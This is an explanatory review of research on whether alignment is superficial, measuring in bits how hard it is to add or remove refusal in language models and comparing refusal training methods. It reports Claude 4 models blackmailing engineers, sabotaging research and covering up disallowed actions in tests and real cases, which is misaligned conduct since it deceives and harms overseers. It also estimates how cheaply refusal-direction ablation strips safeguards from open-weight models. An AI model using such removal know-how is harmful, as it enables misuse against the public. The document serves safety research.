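A program that solved 90 percent of the word problems on its own would presumably be very long, because it would have to interpret English as well as do arithmetic. It could be much shorter if it could call a language model. The complexity *given a model*, $C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$, is the length of the shortest program that reaches the score with access to the model's weights $\theta$, which don't count towards the program's length.

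A model is $(b, \delta)$-adaptable to a task if $C(T_\delta \mid \theta) \le b$. For example, if a 5,000-bit program solves 70 percent of school mathematics problems using a base model, that model is (5,000, 70%)-adaptable to school mathematics.

The superficial alignment hypothesis then becomes the claim that for many useful tasks that are complex without a model, a pre-trained model is $(b, \delta)$-adaptable with a small $b$ and a high $\delta$. Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no principled way to choose the two thresholds, so they plot the best score they can find at each program length, which makes superficiality a matter of degree.

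Task complexity generalizes Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. Like Kolmogorov complexity, it is uncomputable in general, and changing the programming language can shift every value by up to a constant. The researchers use Python and count its libraries as part of the machine, so only the script and the data it loads add to the length. The measure ignores running time and the work of finding the program, so a short program may have taken a lot of training to find.

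### Turning examples, parameters and prompts into programs

An example-based program contains training examples, fine-tunes the model on them and then answers the questions. It compresses the examples using the model's own predictions. A token to which the model gives probability $p$ takes about $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a token with a probability of one half takes 1 bit and one with a probability of one in a thousand takes about 10. The program decodes each batch just before training on it, so later examples take fewer bits as the model learns what they look like.

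A parameter-based program stores newly trained weights, at 16 bits each. The usual method is LoRA, which leaves a weight matrix $W$ as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + AB$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. When $A$ is a single column and $B$ a single row, they contain only 8,192 numbers in total, or 131,072 bits at 16 bits each. But a model has many such matrices, so even a small adapter can take millions of bits. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also use a version of LoRA that learns how many bits to use for each number.

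A prompt-based program stores a compressed prompt and puts it before every question. The prompt can consist of worked examples alone or, as in URIAL, include an explanation of the task.

Of the three methods, prompts gave the best scores among the shortest programs, fine-tuning on a subset of the examples among medium-length programs, and trained parameters among the longest.

### How many bits base models need

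The researchers tested three base models: SmolLM3, with 3 billion parameters, and two versions of Olmo3, with 7 billion and 32 billion. Without adaptation, the models solved between 2.6 and 29.6 percent of the GSM8K mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised the largest model's accuracy to 72.2 percent. In translation from English to French, a program of 3,992 bits raised the 7-billion-parameter model's BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference translations, from 22.63 to 34.43.

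The researchers' scripts take between 2,080 and 8,376 bits before any data is added, so at least 48 percent of the 4,358-bit program is ordinary code that has nothing to do with mathematics. Among programs this short, differences of a few thousand bits may reflect how somebody wrote the script. It is still remarkable that so little information can more than double the accuracy.

Instruction following took longer programs. On IFEval, which checks whether responses obey rules such as "use only lowercase", the models needed programs of slightly more than ten million bits, or 1.25 megabytes, to reach their best scores. By comparison, the main pre-training stage of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo3 model used about 24 terabytes of text.

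Vergara-Browne and colleagues repeated the measurements on randomly initialized and post-trained models to see what each stage of training contributes. Olmo3-7B's best GSM8K accuracy was 1.1 percent with random weights and 67.6 percent after pre-training, but reaching 67.6 percent required a program of about five million bits. After post-training, programs longer than about ten thousand bits hardly improved the scores.

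So pre-training made high scores possible, and post-training let much shorter programs reach them. This fits the hypothesis, but the researchers acknowledge a weakness in the comparison. The post-training data for both model families included training data for GSM8K and IFEval, so the post-trained models' weights already contained some of the information that a program had to supply to the base model.

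### Answers to two critics

Raghavendra and colleagues found that scores keep rising with more examples, which doesn't contradict the restated hypothesis. A program of 1.2 million bits, about the size of one photograph from a standard image dataset, brought Olmo3-32B to 78.4 percent on GSM8K, and even the longest programs did not raise the score substantially further. A score of 72 percent takes only a few thousand bits, but reaching 95 percent might take far more information.

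This is a good answer, but it makes the hypothesis harder to refute. If a critic finds a score that needs a long program, a defender can respond by choosing a lower score. The two sides would have to agree on a target score before they could disagree usefully. For refusal, the chat model's own score is a natural choice.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues answer Chen and colleagues with a specific result. When they adapted Olmo3-7B to GSM8K by training only its output layer, the resulting programs were longer and less accurate than their best ones. A gap in mathematics performance after such training therefore doesn't show that the missing ability takes many bits to elicit. This doesn't affect Chen and colleagues' safety result, because training only the output layer worked in that case.

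### Every measured length is an upper bound

If a program reaches a score, the task complexity is at most that program's length. A short program can therefore support the hypothesis, but failing to find one can't refute it, because a shorter program that nobody has found may exist.

Some of the bounds are probably very loose. SmolLM3's best score on GSM8K required a program of about 50 billion bits, roughly enough to store all three billion of the model's weights. But a program could instead store the training data, about 30 million bits, and repeat the training to obtain the same weights. Vergara-Browne and colleagues use this argument against measuring fine-tuning by the size of the weight changes. It also lowers their own bound by a factor of more than a thousand.

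Better methods can lower the bounds further. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on GSM8K from 76 to 91 percent by training only 13 numbers. These numbers set the strengths of fixed random changes to the model's weight matrices, and many matrices share numbers. At 16 bits each, the 13 numbers take 208 bits, although the script would take many more. By comparison, the smallest standard LoRA adapter for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model has about three million numbers, or 48 million bits.

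This result isn't comparable with the figures for base models, because an instruct model has already been post-trained. Some of the gain may also come from format. In another experiment by Morris and colleagues, which used a different setup, the same model scored 88.2 percent before any training and 91.8 percent with 13 trained numbers.

*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters of a pre-trained model closed up to half of the gap between that model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95 percent of it. At 16 bits each, a hundred parameters take 1,600 bits and ten thousand take 160,000. If this result holds for the tasks Vergara-Browne and colleagues studied, their parameter-based programs are much longer than they need to be.

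A related measure avoids the search for the shortest program by counting what a particular training run taught the model. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, add up the bits needed to encode each training answer just before the model learns from it. They then subtract what the same number of new answers would cost with the finished model:

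$$\mathrm{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i - n\,L_{\text{test}}$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the number of bits used to encode answer $i$ during training, and $L_{\text{test}}$ is the average number used to encode a new answer afterwards. If four training answers take 8, 5, 3 and 2 bits, and new answers take 2 bits each after training, the excess is $18 - 4 \times 2 = 10$ bits.

Random labels give an excess of about zero, because the model learns nothing from them that helps with new examples. *Bits That Count* (2026) used this measure on tasks from arithmetic to instruction following, and found that eliciting an existing ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level. But the measure depends on the training method, so it doesn't give the minimum information a base model needs.

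### The cost of removing refusal

None of these papers measures refusal in bits. The estimates below apply Vergara-Browne and colleagues' method to it, and come from no published study.

In an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the residual stream has 4,096 numbers per token, so a refusal direction has 4,096 numbers too. At 16 bits each, it takes

$$4{,}096 \times 16 = 65{,}536 \text{ bits},$$

or 8 kilobytes. A script that ablates the direction, as Arditi and colleagues did, adds a few thousand more. In Du and colleagues' test, this was enough to cut Llama-3.1-8B Instruct's refusals of harmful requests to 1 percent. If the task is simply not to refuse, this chat model is therefore about (70,000, 99%)-adaptable to it.

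Even 8 kilobytes is probably far too high. The program has free access to the chat model, so it could store a set of harmful and harmless requests and recompute the direction from them. If 64 requests of 15 tokens each are enough, and each token compresses to 4 bits, the requests would take only 3,840 bits, about as much as the script.

This bound matters for models whose weights anyone can download. Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest measuring the danger of releasing a model by how much its weights shorten the shortest program for a harmful task. Refusal training can lengthen that program by at most the number of bytes needed to remove refusal. If the model can do the task with refusal ablated, a few extra kilobytes undo the protection.

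### Why adding refusal can cost far more

The hypothesis concerns the opposite change, from a base model that rarely refuses to a model that refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones. The cost of removing refusal puts no limit on the cost of this change, just as one edit could disable a fraud detector that took a year to write. A short computer program puts the difference in bits:

```python
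def reply(request):
    if is_dangerous(request): return refusal
    return answer(request)
```

Suppose the routine `is_dangerous` is 50,000 characters long, or 400,000 bits at 8 bits per character. The instruction "delete line 2" disables the check completely and takes 13 characters, or 104 bits.

Adding a check to a program that has none takes 320 bits if the file already contains the routine but nothing calls it, because the edit only has to supply the missing 40-character line. If the file doesn't contain the routine, the edit must supply that too, and takes more than 400,000 bits. Removing the check takes 104 bits in both cases. A base model that is good at recognizing harm resembles the file that already contains the routine.

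In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for a similar asymmetry in training. They fine-tuned base models on a dataset split into three equal parts and saved a copy after each part. They then trained earlier copies to imitate the responses of later ones, and later copies to imitate earlier ones. The later copies reached a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons.

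On safety data, the differences ranged from large to negligible. Between the first and last copies of Llama-3-8B, the loss was 0.228 going backwards and 0.271 going forwards. For Llama-2-7B, it was 0.285 and 0.288. The loss also depends on how predictable the target responses are, and the targets differ between the two directions. If later copies write more varied responses, imitating them will give a higher loss even if the change is no harder to make. So the experiment is only weak evidence that adding safe behaviour is harder than removing it.

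### A fair score for selective refusal

One could try to bound the number of bits needed to add refusal by adding a refusal direction to a base model, which again takes 65,536 bits. But this makes base models refuse many harmless requests too. Similarly, when Son and colleagues added refusal directions to chat models, refusals generally rose on harmless prompts that the models had previously answered, though the increase varied widely between model families.

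A program that answers every request with "I can't help with that." would get a perfect score on a test with only harmful requests. The program takes about 250 bits and needs no language model. By Vergara-Browne and colleagues' definition, such a test isn't a complex task, so passing it can't support the hypothesis.

The proportion of harmful requests also affects the measurement. Donoway and colleagues show that if a rule applies to a fraction $\pi$ of inputs and improves the result on each by $\Delta$, learning it improves the average by only $\pi\Delta$. If 1 percent of requests are harmful, a model that never refuses scores 99 percent, so a program of zero bits would seem to be almost enough.

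A simple remedy is to give both kinds of request equal weight:

$$B = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{share of harmful requests refused} + \text{share of harmless requests answered}\right)$$

A model that refuses everything scores 50 percent, and so does one that answers everything. In Du and colleagues' results, the Llama-3.1-8B base model refused 21 percent of harmful requests and 1 percent of harmless ones, so it scores 60 percent. The Instruct model refused 98 percent of harmful requests and 0 percent of harmless ones, so it scores 99 percent. With its own refusal direction added, the base model answers only 41 percent of harmless requests, so it would score at most 70.5 percent even if it refused every harmful one. Adding the direction therefore closes less than a third of the gap between the base and Instruct models.

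The test also needs harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, because otherwise a short list of alarming words might separate the two almost perfectly. It must require useful answers to the harmless requests.

### Candidate bounds on the cost of adding refusal

Earlier experiments provide rough bounds, though none used such a test. The table leaves out the scripts. Its figures for the training examples are based on an assumed average of 200 tokens per example, including the request, at 2 bits per token.

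| Change to a base model | Approximate bits | Result |
|---|---|---|
| URIAL prompt (Llama-2-70b) | 15,000 | Safety score rises from 1.50 to 4.96 out of 5 |
| Refusal direction (Llama-3.1-8B) | 66,000 | Refusals of harmless requests rise from 1% to 59% |
| 1,280 training examples (Llama-3.1-8B) | 500,000 | Refuses 96% of harmful requests, answers 80% of harmless lookalikes |
| New output layer (Llama-2-7B) | 2.1 billion | Share of worst-rated answers to harmful requests falls from 66% to 0% |

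The prompt has the lowest bound, lower even than the bound for storing a refusal direction. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so each of the prompt's 1,011 tokens takes at most 15 bits without compression, for a total of at most 15,165 bits. Adding refusal may therefore need no longer a program than removing it, at least on a test as easy as Lin and colleagues'. That test had no harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, however, and the prompt's balanced score could be much lower on a test that includes them.

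The training examples are the only entry in the table with results on such requests. They come from Kim and Kim's experiment with explanations that name the harmful act, and the two percentages give a balanced score of 88 percent. The same number of examples with stock refusals and explanations gave 68.5 percent. So the scores of two programs of similar length can differ by almost 20 points, and a single attempt is weak evidence of the best possible score at a given length.

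A short program that may be more selective combines two directions. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi et al., 2025) compares the model's activations with a "condition vector" while the model processes a prompt, and adds the refusal direction only if they are similar enough. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the two vectors would take 131,072 bits, or 16 kilobytes, plus a few settings. If this worked on a base model, the condition vector would do the job of `is_dangerous`, and the base model's own activations would supply most of that routine.

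### An experiment that would give the number

The experiment could use Olmo3, whose training data is public. Researchers would search for the shortest programs that make the model refuse selectively, and plot the best balanced score at each length. The target would be the score of a chat model built on the same base model.

The test set should consist of matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests, like those in Son and colleagues' 213 sets. But they kept only sets that all six of their models handled correctly, so those models would score 100 percent. A new test should keep the difficult pairs, include ordinary requests, and not count admissions of ignorance as refusals.

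The programs should include prompts, small sets of examples, adapters of many sizes and pairs of vectors like those of Lee and colleagues. The training method should vary too. Morris and colleagues trained only 13 numbers and got 91 percent on GSM8K with reinforcement learning, but 83 percent with supervised fine-tuning. A search that used only supervised fine-tuning might therefore greatly overestimate the length of the shortest program that produces refusal.

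Another difficulty is that a base model has to learn to follow instructions as well as to refuse, and for IFEval, learning to follow instructions alone took about ten million bits. Subtracting the program length for a helpful assistant from the length for one that also refuses wouldn't isolate refusal, because both lengths are upper bounds and the difference between two upper bounds isn't a bound on anything. It would be better to start with a base model fine-tuned on instructions without any safety examples, as Li and Kim did with LIMA's data. The length of the program that makes this model refuse selectively would directly bound the number of bits needed for refusal, provided that the instruction data taught the model nothing about harm.

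Two controls would help interpret the result. A word filter that uses no model should do badly; if it does well, the test is too easy. The same search on a randomly initialized model should also fail, which would show that the short programs depend on what the model learned in pre-training.

If a program of 50,000 bits matched the chat model's balanced score, the hypothesis would hold for selective refusal on that test, however much post-training the developers had used. If the best programs scored well below the chat model until they reached tens of millions of bits, post-training would probably have supplied much of the judgement itself. That conclusion would be provisional, since someone could still find a shorter program.

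## How the training method changes the way refusal is built

Official chat models differ in base model, data and training method all at once, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the method. Some researchers have therefore post-trained models themselves and examined what the training changed inside them.

### Small changes to the weights

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 medium, a small base model from 2019, to write less toxic text. They first looked for the source of the toxicity. Each transformer layer contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token's vector separately. In GPT-2 medium, each MLP holds 4,096 vectors and adds them to the residual stream in amounts that depend on the input. Some of these vectors made insults and swear words more likely. Subtracting one of them from the last layer's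 activations lowered the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305.

The researchers then used direct preference optimization, which makes preferred texts more likely and rejected ones less likely, relative to the original model. After training on about 6,000 pairs of texts, the toxicity score was 0.208, but the weights had barely changed and the toxic vectors remained. Many tiny changes in earlier layers had together shifted the residual stream so that it activated those vectors less. When the researchers made seven of the vectors easier to activate, the score went back up to 0.458.

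So the training bypassed an ability from pre-training without removing it, as the superficial alignment hypothesis would predict. But refusal has to depend on what the user asks, and GPT-2 didn't have to judge any requests. Its residual stream shifted in much the same direction for different prompts, so a fairly constant push away from bad language may have been enough.

In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on an artificial language in which each input combines an operation with some text. Whether an input counted as unsafe depended on the combination, much as "design" can apply to a bicycle or a bomb. They then trained the models to answer unsafe inputs with a single "null" token, using supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimization or unlearning (which also makes the unsafe answer less likely).

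With each method, the change in the MLP weights was small and acted mainly on unsafe inputs. Its output also pointed largely in directions that the original weights hardly used. In those layers, then, safety training added something new and did not merely strengthen what was there. If $W$ is the original weight matrix and $\Delta W$ the change, the researchers could strengthen the effect by using

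$$W + \alpha\,\Delta W, \qquad \alpha > 1.$$

This made the model with supervised fine-tuning more robust to jailbreaks and preserved its performance on safe inputs.

Safety training also produced one dominant direction in the activations for unsafe inputs, which accounted for about 62 percent of their variance. For safe inputs, the figure was 12 percent. This direction closely resembles a refusal direction, but the experiment made such a direction likely by using the same one-token answer for every unsafe input. Stock refusals in real training data are nearly as uniform, so the dominant direction may come from teaching one answer to many different requests, a practice developers could change. Jain and colleagues found similar clusters of safe and unsafe inputs in Llama 2 and Llama 3, but there they compared base models with official chat models, which had also learned to follow instructions.

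### Three ways to train the same base models

*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (September 2026) describes a more direct comparison. The researchers trained three base models, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B, in three ways:

- *Supervised fine-tuning* used 16,000 harmless requests from Alpaca and 4,000 requests from a safety dataset called BeaverTails, each with a suitable response.
- *Reasoning-augmented fine-tuning* added written reasoning about whether the request was harmful, which GPT-4o had generated. The model learned to write this reasoning before its answer.
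- *ORPO* (odds ratio preference optimization) used pairs of preferred and rejected responses.

ORPO combines ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred response $y^+$ with a penalty for giving the rejected response $y^-$ too much probability:

$$L = L_{\text{SFT}}(y^+) + \lambda \ln\left(1 + \frac{\mathrm{odds}(y^-)}{\mathrm{odds}(y^+)}\right), \qquad \mathrm{odds}(y) = \frac{P(y)}{1 - P(y)}$$

Here $P(y)$ is the response's average probability per token, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. If both responses have a probability of 0.5, the logarithm is 0.69. If training moves them to 0.8 and 0.2, it falls to 0.06. Unlike direct preference optimization, ORPO doesn't compare the model with its original version.

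The researchers tested each model on two sets of jailbreaks. StrongREJECT has 420 prompts containing harmful requests, either stated directly or disguised in one of six standard ways, such as role-play or a simple cipher. WildJailbreak has 2,000 prompts, which are more varied. The researchers also used 250 harmless prompts from XSTest that resemble harmful ones. The last column of the table gives the balanced score, computed here from the StrongREJECT and XSTest results. All figures are percentages.

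| Model | Training | WildJailbreak attacks that worked | StrongREJECT attacks that worked | Harmless lookalikes refused | Balanced score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None (base) | 55.5 | 65.5 | 6.0 | 64 |
| | Supervised | 47.8 | 34.3 | 59.6 | 53 |
| | With reasoning | 45.3 | 6.7 | 42.8 | 75 |
| | ORPO | 21.8 | 1.2 | 34.4 | 82 |
| Gemma-2-9B | None (base) | 59.1 | 72.1 | 0.4 | 64 |
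| | Supervised | 44.2 | 31.0 | 36.0 | 67 |
| | With reasoning | 38.6 | 7.9 | 0.8 | 96 |
| | ORPO | 3.4 | 0.0 | 31.6 | 84 |
| Qwen3-8B | None (base) | 51.2 | 33.3 | 17.2 | 75 |
| | Supervised | 35.3 | 7.4 | 62.4 | 65 |
| | With reasoning | 36.6 | 4.3 | 24.0 | 86 |
| | ORPO | 18.8 | 3.8 | 32.0 | 82 |

In Llama and Qwen, plain supervised fine-tuning gave a lower balanced score than no training at all. The models refused more, but they became worse at choosing what to refuse. (The score flatters the base models somewhat, because a rambling response counts as neither harmful nor a refusal.)

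Adding reasoning improved results on both StrongREJECT and XSTest in every model. The improvement was largest in Gemma, where refusals of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones fell from 36.0 to 0.8 percent. Both kinds of fine-tuning train the model to predict the next token of a given response, and they use the same requests, so only the text of the responses differs. The paper attributes the improvement to the training objective, but it looks like a larger version of Kim and Kim's result, in which explaining what was wrong with a request led to far more selective refusals than a stock apology.

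On WildJailbreak, reasoning helped only a little in Llama and Gemma and not at all in Qwen. In one case, a user asked for social media posts hinting that a public figure had joined the January 6 crowd. Llama produced reasoning that creative and persuasive content wasn't harmful, then wrote the posts. Gemma also did worse on a sample of MMLU questions after reasoning training than after plain fine-tuning, answering about 42 percent correctly compared with about 53 percent.

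ORPO was best at stopping attacks, but it was also trained on different data. It needs pairs of responses, so the researchers used a separate set of 11,179 prompts built from BeaverTails. Its advantage could come from the method, the data or training on examples of what not to write.

### Where the refusal direction moves

The researchers used 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts to compute a refusal direction at every layer of each model. In all three models, all three training methods moved the direction away from the base model's. Du and colleagues had found the same change in official chat models, so it doesn't depend on any one company's training.

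The methods also produced different refusal directions. The directions from supervised fine-tuning and ORPO were more similar to each other than either was to the direction from reasoning training. Supervised fine-tuning shares its requests and loss function with reasoning training, but not with ORPO. In both supervised fine-tuning and ORPO, however, the model responds without reasoning first. The content of the responses therefore seems to matter more for the refusal direction than the loss function does.

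Reasoning training also changed how the refusal signal built up across layers. The signal here is the difference between average activations on harmful and harmless prompts, relative to the size of the activations. In Llama and Qwen models trained with supervised fine-tuning or ORPO, this difference peaked between the middle and the end of the network, then declined. With reasoning training, it rose gradually across the layers, without a sharp peak. The contrast was less clear in Gemma.

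One possible reason is that a model that reasons first doesn't have to settle on refusing before it writes anything, so the signal at the end of the prompt could be weaker. This explanation fits Qwen, which always wrote out its reasoning, better than Llama, which often refused direct requests without any visible reasoning.

Spreading the refusal signal over more layers would not by itself make it harder to remove, because Arditi and colleagues ablated the refusal direction at every layer. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* does not include directional ablation. Its closest test subtracted multiples of the refusal direction at five layers of the Gemma model trained with ORPO. Refusals of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones fell from 31.6 to 20.4 percent, while successful attacks rose only from 3.2 to 4.0 percent. Refusal of harmful requests may have been robust, or the subtraction may have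 been too weak to affect it.

The same ambiguity affects the paper's conclusion about general abilities. Adding the refusal direction at a strength of 10 reduced Llama's MMLU accuracy to between 0 and 4 percent, while Gemma's hardly changed even at 20. The researchers infer that safety and general ability are more separate in Gemma. But if Gemma's activations are larger, the same strength changes them less relative to their size.

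The researchers also swapped activations between harmful and harmless prompts to find which components refusal depends on in each model. In Llama, the component with the largest effect after plain fine-tuning was an attention head, which moves information between tokens, and it worked against refusal. After reasoning training, the component with the largest effect was an MLP that supported refusal. In Qwen, MLPs had the largest effect under every training method. In Gemma, supervised fine-tuning and ORPO spread the effect so evenly across components that their ranking changed a lot with the choice of prompts. How a model implements refusal evidently depends on the base model as well as the training.

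All nine trained models have 8 or 9 billion parameters, and none went through online reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own responses. The researchers left it out to keep the data comparable, but developers often use it for official chat models. Small differences also call for caution, because when the researchers ran the same Gemma model twice under matched conditions, it refused 18 of the 256 harmless prompts in the first run and answered them in the second.

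### Training a model to refuse without the direction

If training determines how a model refuses, it might be possible to train a model whose refusals don't depend on one direction. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, attempted this with a method called DeepRefusal. They computed a chat model's refusal direction $r$ once, then fine-tuned the model to refuse harmful requests while randomly ablating that direction:

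$$h'_{l,t} = h_{l,t} - Q_l\,M_{l,t}\,(h_{l,t} \cdot r)\,r$$

Here $h_{l,t}$ is the activation at layer $l$ and token $t$. $Q_l$ and $M_{l,t}$ are each 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. At $p = 0.5$, this removes the component at about a quarter of layer-token pairs. The model still has to produce the refusal, so it can't rely on that component alone.

The training set had 2,000 harmful requests, 4,000 ordinary conversations and 500 examples meant to limit over-refusal. Some refusals came after the opening of a harmful answer, as in Qi and colleagues' recovery training. Training took about 45 minutes on one GPU.

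For the main test, Xie and colleagues computed a new refusal direction for each trained model and ablated it. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that the models then answered. The two middle columns are for models trained on the same data without random ablation.

| Chat model | As released | Plain refusal training | Refusal training with harmful openings | DeepRefusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
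| Llama-3-8B | 92.5 | 83.5 | 77.7 | 0.2 |
| Llama-2-7B | 90.4 | 73.3 | 80.6 | 36.9 |
| Gemma-7B | 78.9 | 77.5 | 77.4 | 0.0 |

More of the usual refusal training did little to protect the three models. DeepRefusal almost completely protected two of them, but Llama 2 still answered more than a third of the requests. The paper also gives a figure of 3.3 percent for Llama 3 at the same setting.

The method's results depend on how much it ablates. In Llama 3, the attack still worked 73.5 percent of the time at $p = 0.3$, where training removed the component at only 9 percent of positions. The model could probably still pass the signal through the other positions. At $p = 0.7$ the attack never worked, but the model refused 40.5 percent of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, up from 28.5 percent at $p = 0.5$. Using a separate direction for each layer, or recomputing the direction during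 training, removed nearly all the protection.

At $p = 0.5$, DeepRefusal caused a moderate loss in other abilities. Llama 3's MMLU score hardly changed, and its accuracy in school mathematics fell from 75.4 to 72.4 percent. Its MT-Bench score for conversation fell more, from 6.89 to 5.94, though plain refusal training also lowered it, to 6.27. Compared with plain refusal training, DeepRefusal reduced over-refusal, meaning refusals of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, in three models but raised it from 20.0 to 30.5 percent in Gemma. The paper gives no over-refusal figures for the models as released, so the total effect is unclear.

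One of the control experiments helps answer whether weakness to attacks that supply the first few tokens of a harmful response is the same property as weakness to ablation of the refusal direction. Training Llama 3 with harmful openings but no ablation reduced the success rate of attacks that supply such an opening to 3.0 percent, but ablating the refusal direction still worked 77.7 percent of the time. After training with ablation but no harmful openings, ablation stopped working altogether, while supplied openings worked 83.7 percent of the time. Because each kind of training left the other weakness almost unchanged, the two are not the same property, though they may still have a common origin in ordinary chat models.

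### Whether removability comes from post-training as such

DeepRefusal is a form of post-training, so post-training doesn't inevitably produce refusal that depends on one direction. Arditi and colleagues found that dependence in every chat model they tested, but it looks more like the default result of common training methods. Ordinary refusal training rewards the model for refusing, and once one mechanism works, the training adds no pressure to develop a second.

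It is unclear whether training methods can make refusal hard to remove by any method of attack. Xie and colleagues also ablated directions found with Wollschläger and colleagues' methods, and this failed too. But they didn't report ablating several directions together, which had worked better than ablating a single one in Gemma 2 2B. They also excluded fine-tuning attacks, which had quickly undone Llama 2's safety training in Qi and colleagues' tests and which DeepRefusal doesn't directly guard against.

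CircuitBreaker, another defence in the comparison, trains a model to disrupt its own harmful activations. How well it worked depended heavily on which direction the researchers ablated. The defended Llama 3 model answered only 1.2 percent of harmful requests when they ablated the direction computed from that model, but 48.0 percent when they used the direction from the original model.

DeepRefusal also bears on the superficial alignment hypothesis. A model that refuses without the component along $r$ must get its information about harm from somewhere else. The 2,000 training examples seem unlikely to have taught Llama 3 to recognize harm all over again. More plausibly, the model already represented harm in other directions, as Zhao and colleagues' work suggests, and the training connected those directions to refusal. If so, the training made refusal harder to remove while adding little new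 knowledge, which means that neither the ease nor the difficulty of removing refusal is a good measure of how much post-training added.

### How far alignment training carries over

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic studied a related weakness in much larger models, whose good behaviour didn't always carry over to new situations. Their tests concern harmful actions more than refusals, and the results don't involve refusal directions. They investigated why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers or sabotaged research in fictional dilemmas, and concluded that the main cause was a gap in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of chat without tools. In situations the training didn't cover, the model tended to fall back on what it had learned in pre-training about how an AI in such a story behaves. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet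 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

Fine-tuning Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 scenarios much like the test, in all of which the assistant behaved well, reduced misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 percent. When the responses also discussed the ethics of the situation, misbehaviour fell to about 3 percent. The best dataset was quite different from the test. In it, users described their own ethical dilemmas and the assistant gave them advice. This dataset was about a tenth of the size, worked at least as well, and gave better results on a broader assessment of the model's behaviour.

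The quality of the advice mattered a lot. In the last step of preparing the dataset, Claude rewrote each response to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19 percent instead of about 1 percent.

The Anthropic experiment is the third in which models learned more from responses that explain a judgement than from responses that only act on it, after Kim and Kim's and the comparison of training methods in Llama, Gemma and Qwen. The agreement is encouraging because the Anthropic experiment used a much larger model and measured harmful actions instead of refusals. In the last two experiments, though, language models wrote at least part of the training text, so those models may have supplied some of the judgement.

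Kutasov and colleagues also trained a base model on texts about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs, before any chat training. With a large enough set of documents, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models with identical alignment fine-tuning can end up with different values if they were first trained on documents describing different standards of behaviour. This fits the idea that post-training relies heavily on earlier training, but here the researchers designed the earlier training to have this effect.

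These methods have not ended misbehaviour. Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, described notable cases of unwanted behaviour by Claude and other AI systems, including cyber exploits against real people and systems and attempts to cover up disallowed actions. Lindsey's team at Anthropic investigates the causes of such cases and also wants to use research on models' inner workings to predict how training will affect their alignment. The cases alone don't show whether alignment training failed to generalise or had some other flaw.
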